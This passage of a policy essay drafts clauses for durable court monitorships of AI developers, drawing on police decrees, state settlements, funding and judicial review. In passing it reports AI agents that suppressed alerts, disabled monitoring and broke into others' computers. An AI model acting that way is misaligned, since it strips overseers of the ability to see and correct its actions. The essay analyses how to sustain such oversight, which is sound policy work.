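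Offices rarely change hands independently, because a good year for a party tends to help it in many places. Suppose the correlation between the two offices is 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always match. The chance that both are hostile rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and the chance of surviving both elections falls to 25/64, about 39%. At a correlation of 1, the second office adds no protection. If the two offices tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.5, the chance that both are hostile is 1/8.

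| Who must want to end the monitorship | Chance of surviving both elections |
|---|---|
| One office | 25% |
| One office, plus a judge who grants three requests in four | 39% |
| Two offices that tend to agree | 39% |
| Two independent offices | 56% |
| Two offices that tend to disagree | 77% |

Adding an enforcer from the opposing party therefore helps more than adding another ally. Adding a third independent office would also give 77%, so one opposing-party enforcer helps as much as two extra offices whose politics are unrelated.

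The row with the judge assumes that a hostile office makes one request per term and that the judge grants it at the same rate as judges granted joint requests in the police cases, a rate based on only four rulings. A judge who refused half the requests would help as much as a second independent office.

The even odds are an assumption, and an election winner who opposes a monitorship may have more urgent things to do than end it. Attorneys general of both parties might also back away together if voters everywhere came to think that oversight was eliminating jobs.

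### An end tied to measured compliance

An order can require measured results before oversight ends. This makes an early exit harder to justify, because the office seeking it has to account for those results, but does not rule it out. In Cleveland, the monitor's counts helped defeat a request to end oversight early, while in New Orleans the judge ended the decree although the wind-down work was incomplete.

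As Chicago shows, oversight may run for decades if every paragraph of an agreement has to reach the top grade and stay there, and each new duty moves the end further away. The settlement with Education Management Corporation limited this risk with a fixed term, so the company knew when oversight would end if it complied. The attorneys general could extend the term by up to two years if the company failed to achieve and maintain substantial compliance, and the company could challenge the extension in court.

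The National Association of Attorneys General article found no state monitorship that had ended early. That is mildly encouraging for agreements of this type, but the article names only two people who had monitored multistate settlements, so there had been few chances for one to end early.

The 2021 Justice Department review suggested ending oversight in parts, so that a monitor stops assessing a section once a city has achieved and sustained compliance with it. For an AI developer, a year of good results on one model would not prove much about the next:

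> The monitor stops regularly testing a duty once the company has met the pass mark for a year and on at least two new models, but may still retest it without notice. The monitorship ends when regular testing of every duty has stopped. If anyone asks the judge to end it sooner, the monitor files a list of the duties the company has not yet met.

The last sentence would give a judge the neutral response that Cleveland's judge considered requesting but did not request. The pass mark should allow for an occasional failed drill, because even a reliable halt system will sometimes fail by chance.

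### Public reports

Public reports make a monitorship harder to abandon because they give the judge evidence that does not depend on the parties and show voters and journalists what an official is giving up. They are not enough on their own, since New Orleans had years of public reports and still left its monitorship early.

The gap between private and public information may be especially wide for AI. According to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California but had made only 27 of them public. If the state dropped its case, the public would know much less about the other incidents than the officials who dropped it.

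Security is the obvious cost, and lawsuits are another. ComplexDiscovery warns that the records Meta creates for its auditor may be open to demands from people suing the company in other cases. A company that expects this will write less down and fight harder over what the monitor may publish. One answer is to fix the contents of the report and let the company object only to particular passages:

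> Every six months the monitor publishes the number of incidents, the results of every test and the company's response. The company has ten days to ask the judge to remove a passage that would create a security risk. The monitor publishes everything else on the thirtieth day.

Without the fixed date, an office that no longer wants the reports could let a dispute about one paragraph hold up the whole document.

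### Money set aside in advance

A company that pays its monitor month by month can dispute the bills, as Cleveland did. An enforcing office that approves the monitor's budget can delay it, which is a weakness of Google's technical committee. Either can stop the work this way without ending the monitorship. If the company instead pays the whole cost into an account that the court controls, neither can use funding to stop the work.

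The deposit need not be large for a big developer. Suppose the monitor costs $10 million a year, about twice Chicago's recent annual bill, for ten years. If the account earns 4% a year and the monitor draws the money at the start of each year, the company would have to deposit about $84 million. That is about 0.5% of what Meta agreed to pay in its settlement with the states.

A large fund encourages spending, so the order should also set a spending limit. The Justice Department review recommended annual caps that a court could adjust as an organisation makes progress and suggested trying flat fees instead of hourly billing. A flat fee removes the incentive to bill more hours, but a lazy monitor would be paid the same as a diligent one, so the judge still has to review the work.

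> Within 30 days the company pays ten years of the monitor's costs into an account that the court controls. The monitor draws a flat yearly fee and approved testing costs. Only the court may stop a payment. When the monitorship ends, the company gets back any money left in the account.

The refund gives the company a reason to comply sooner. Nobody in the cases above has tested such a fund against a hostile office, and a fund can't keep a monitor in place after the monitor loses the legal right to be there, so it would not have helped at Glencore.

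### A named successor

A monitorship can also end because the monitor leaves and nobody fills the post. The Education Management Corporation settlement required the company and the attorneys general to agree on any replacement, so either side could have stalled. The order for an AI developer should name a deputy who takes over at once and let the judge choose the permanent replacement.

The other kind of successor is the body that takes over oversight after the monitorship ends. The 2021 Justice Department review called for responsibility for monitoring to shift gradually to the agency or a local oversight body. The police cases suggest that this works only if the local body has power of its own. Pittsburgh's citizen review board could not make officers testify, and Louisville's inspector general cannot enforce his recommendations.

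For AI, the most likely candidate is a state office such as the one New York's RAISE Act sets up for large developers. A settlement can give such an office records and test equipment but not new legal powers, so the company would have to agree to the tests in advance.

> If the monitor leaves, the deputy takes over the same day, and the judge appoints a replacement within 60 days. When the monitorship ends, the monitor gives all records and testing tools to the state's AI oversight office. For three more years, that office may repeat any test once a year at the company's expense.

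Gallo and colleagues found that corporate violations returned to their old level after monitors left, and the three extra years address this problem. An annual test is a much lighter check than a monitor, and it is unclear how much of the benefit it would keep.

### A basis in statute

The rules on when the federal government uses monitors are mostly in memos, which each new administration can replace. In April 2021 the Justice Department withdrew a November 2018 memo that had limited consent decrees. The guidance that replaced it included a disclaimer that it created no rights anyone could enforce in court, so its good advice on caps and public reports could be relied on only while the officials who wrote it were in office. The White House accord is even weaker, since the companies' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary, as Stan reports.

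To undo a statute, opponents need a majority in the legislature and usually the signature of a governor or president. But a law that only permits oversight can go unused. The 1994 police law was in force throughout 2025, while the Justice Department was dropping cases under it. A durable statute would require a monitor once a court has found certain facts, and would let someone else act if the attorney general won't:

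> If a court finds that a developer lost control of an AI agent and that the agent broke into someone else's computers, the court must appoint a monitor for at least three years. If the attorney general does not apply within 90 days, a district attorney may.

The main threat to a state law of this kind is pre-emption by Congress. In November 2025 a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a plan to pre-empt state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). This suggests that attorneys general of both parties will defend their authority, even if they disagree about how to use it.

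A mandatory monitor rule would cover even a developer whose agent did trivial damage and whose managers fixed the cause the next day. Legislators would also have to define "lost control" years before anyone knew what the next incident would look like, and could update the definition only as quickly as they could pass an amendment. Statutes can also shorten oversight, as the prison law of 1996 did.

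### The case against oversight that nobody can end

In the survival figures, a hostile election winner is a hazard, but voters may have elected that person partly because of a promise to end the oversight. An attorney general who believes a monitor is wasting money or slowing useful technology is doing the job by trying to remove it. Every feature that protects a monitor from being removed for bad reasons also makes it harder to remove when there is good reason to.

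Magnuson made a less familiar version of this complaint. In his view, the Minneapolis decree would have let legislators and city executives avoid responsibility by blaming the court for any failure in the police department or the city's response to crime. He thought the money, including $750,000 a year for the monitor, would be better spent on hiring police officers. Similarly, a governor or a company asked why a dangerous AI model reached the public could blame the monitor.

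Oversight can also outlive its purpose. Suffolk County's decree on police hiring is 40 years old. People can end up paying for a decree their county signed before they were born, and the lawyers enforcing it may have built careers on the case.

For AI, the most serious problem may be outdated technical rules. Boone reports, from California's complaint, that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An order written in September might have contained no test for that. It might also have required the company to keep passing tests that no longer mattered while its engineers could have been working on the new problem. Microsoft's order became outdated in much the same way.

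Anyone who designs a monitorship to be hard to abandon has to accept that opponents could use the same features for bad ends. Suppose an administration wanted AI models to favour its political views and settled a lawsuit on terms that gave a monitor power over how a company trained them. A ten-year court order, a prepaid budget and an enforcer in a sympathetic state would then protect that monitor from the next administration.

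These objections are serious, though the one about voters is weaker for a company than for a city, because voters don't elect a company's managers. That objection is also about who decides and how, so it supports giving a new attorney general a fair hearing more than it supports letting that person end a monitorship by notice, as at Glencore, without reasons that anyone can check.

The worries about technical rules and about abuse are harder to answer. Limiting durable orders to duties with a visible outcome, such as stopping a job when told to, partly protects against abuse. A monitor who can only check whether such duties were met has little room to impose political views.

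### Review dates and changes by the judge

The 2021 Justice Department review proposed that every decree with a state or local government include a hearing within five years, at which the organisation could present evidence of progress and ask for release from all or part of the order. It noted that recent police decrees had expected compliance within five years, but that the target had often passed without a formal assessment. It also proposed that the judge evaluate the monitor after the first two or three years, with comments from the parties and the public, before any reappointment. The court would then decide whether to keep the monitor separately from whether to continue the oversight.

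A five-year hearing always comes after at least one presidential election, so a new administration would be heard but could not act alone. The order could also shift the burden of proof after five years. Until then, anyone who wanted to end the monitorship would have to show that the company was complying. Afterward, the monitorship would lapse unless someone showed that the company was still failing to comply, as the prison law already requires.

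> After five years the judge holds a public hearing. The monitorship then ends unless the evidence shows that the company is still not meeting a duty in this order. The monitor or any enforcing party may present that evidence.

The monitor needs the right to speak at that hearing because every enforcing party might have turned hostile by then. But a monitor who argues for more oversight is also arguing for more income, so the judge should rely on test results rather than the monitor's opinion. A flat fee and a limit on reappointment would reduce this conflict of interest but not eliminate it.

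Five years is too long to wait to update technical rules, and going back to court and meeting the *Rufo* test is a slow way to change a software test. Meta's settlement avoids part of this problem because some of its targets rise as the industry improves, without a return to court. Meta must use its best efforts to make its model for spotting under-13 users at least as accurate, by one measure, as the best qualifying commercial product. It must also record its reasons when it decides not to adopt an industry development.

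An order for an AI developer could go further and separate the duties from the tests. It might require the developer to keep test agents isolated and list the tests in an annex. Those tests might begin with attempts to reach the internet and later add a search for messages between agents.

> Only the judge may change a duty. The company, the monitor or an enforcing party may propose a new test at any time. The test takes effect after 30 days unless someone objects, in which case the judge decides.

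This clause also has a weakness. If the company proposed an easier test and no enforcing party was paying attention, the test would take effect by default and the monitorship would survive in name only. The monitor could object, and so could a second enforcing party if the order had one. The judge could also require the company to show that any replacement would have caught the failures the old test caught, including the ones from July.
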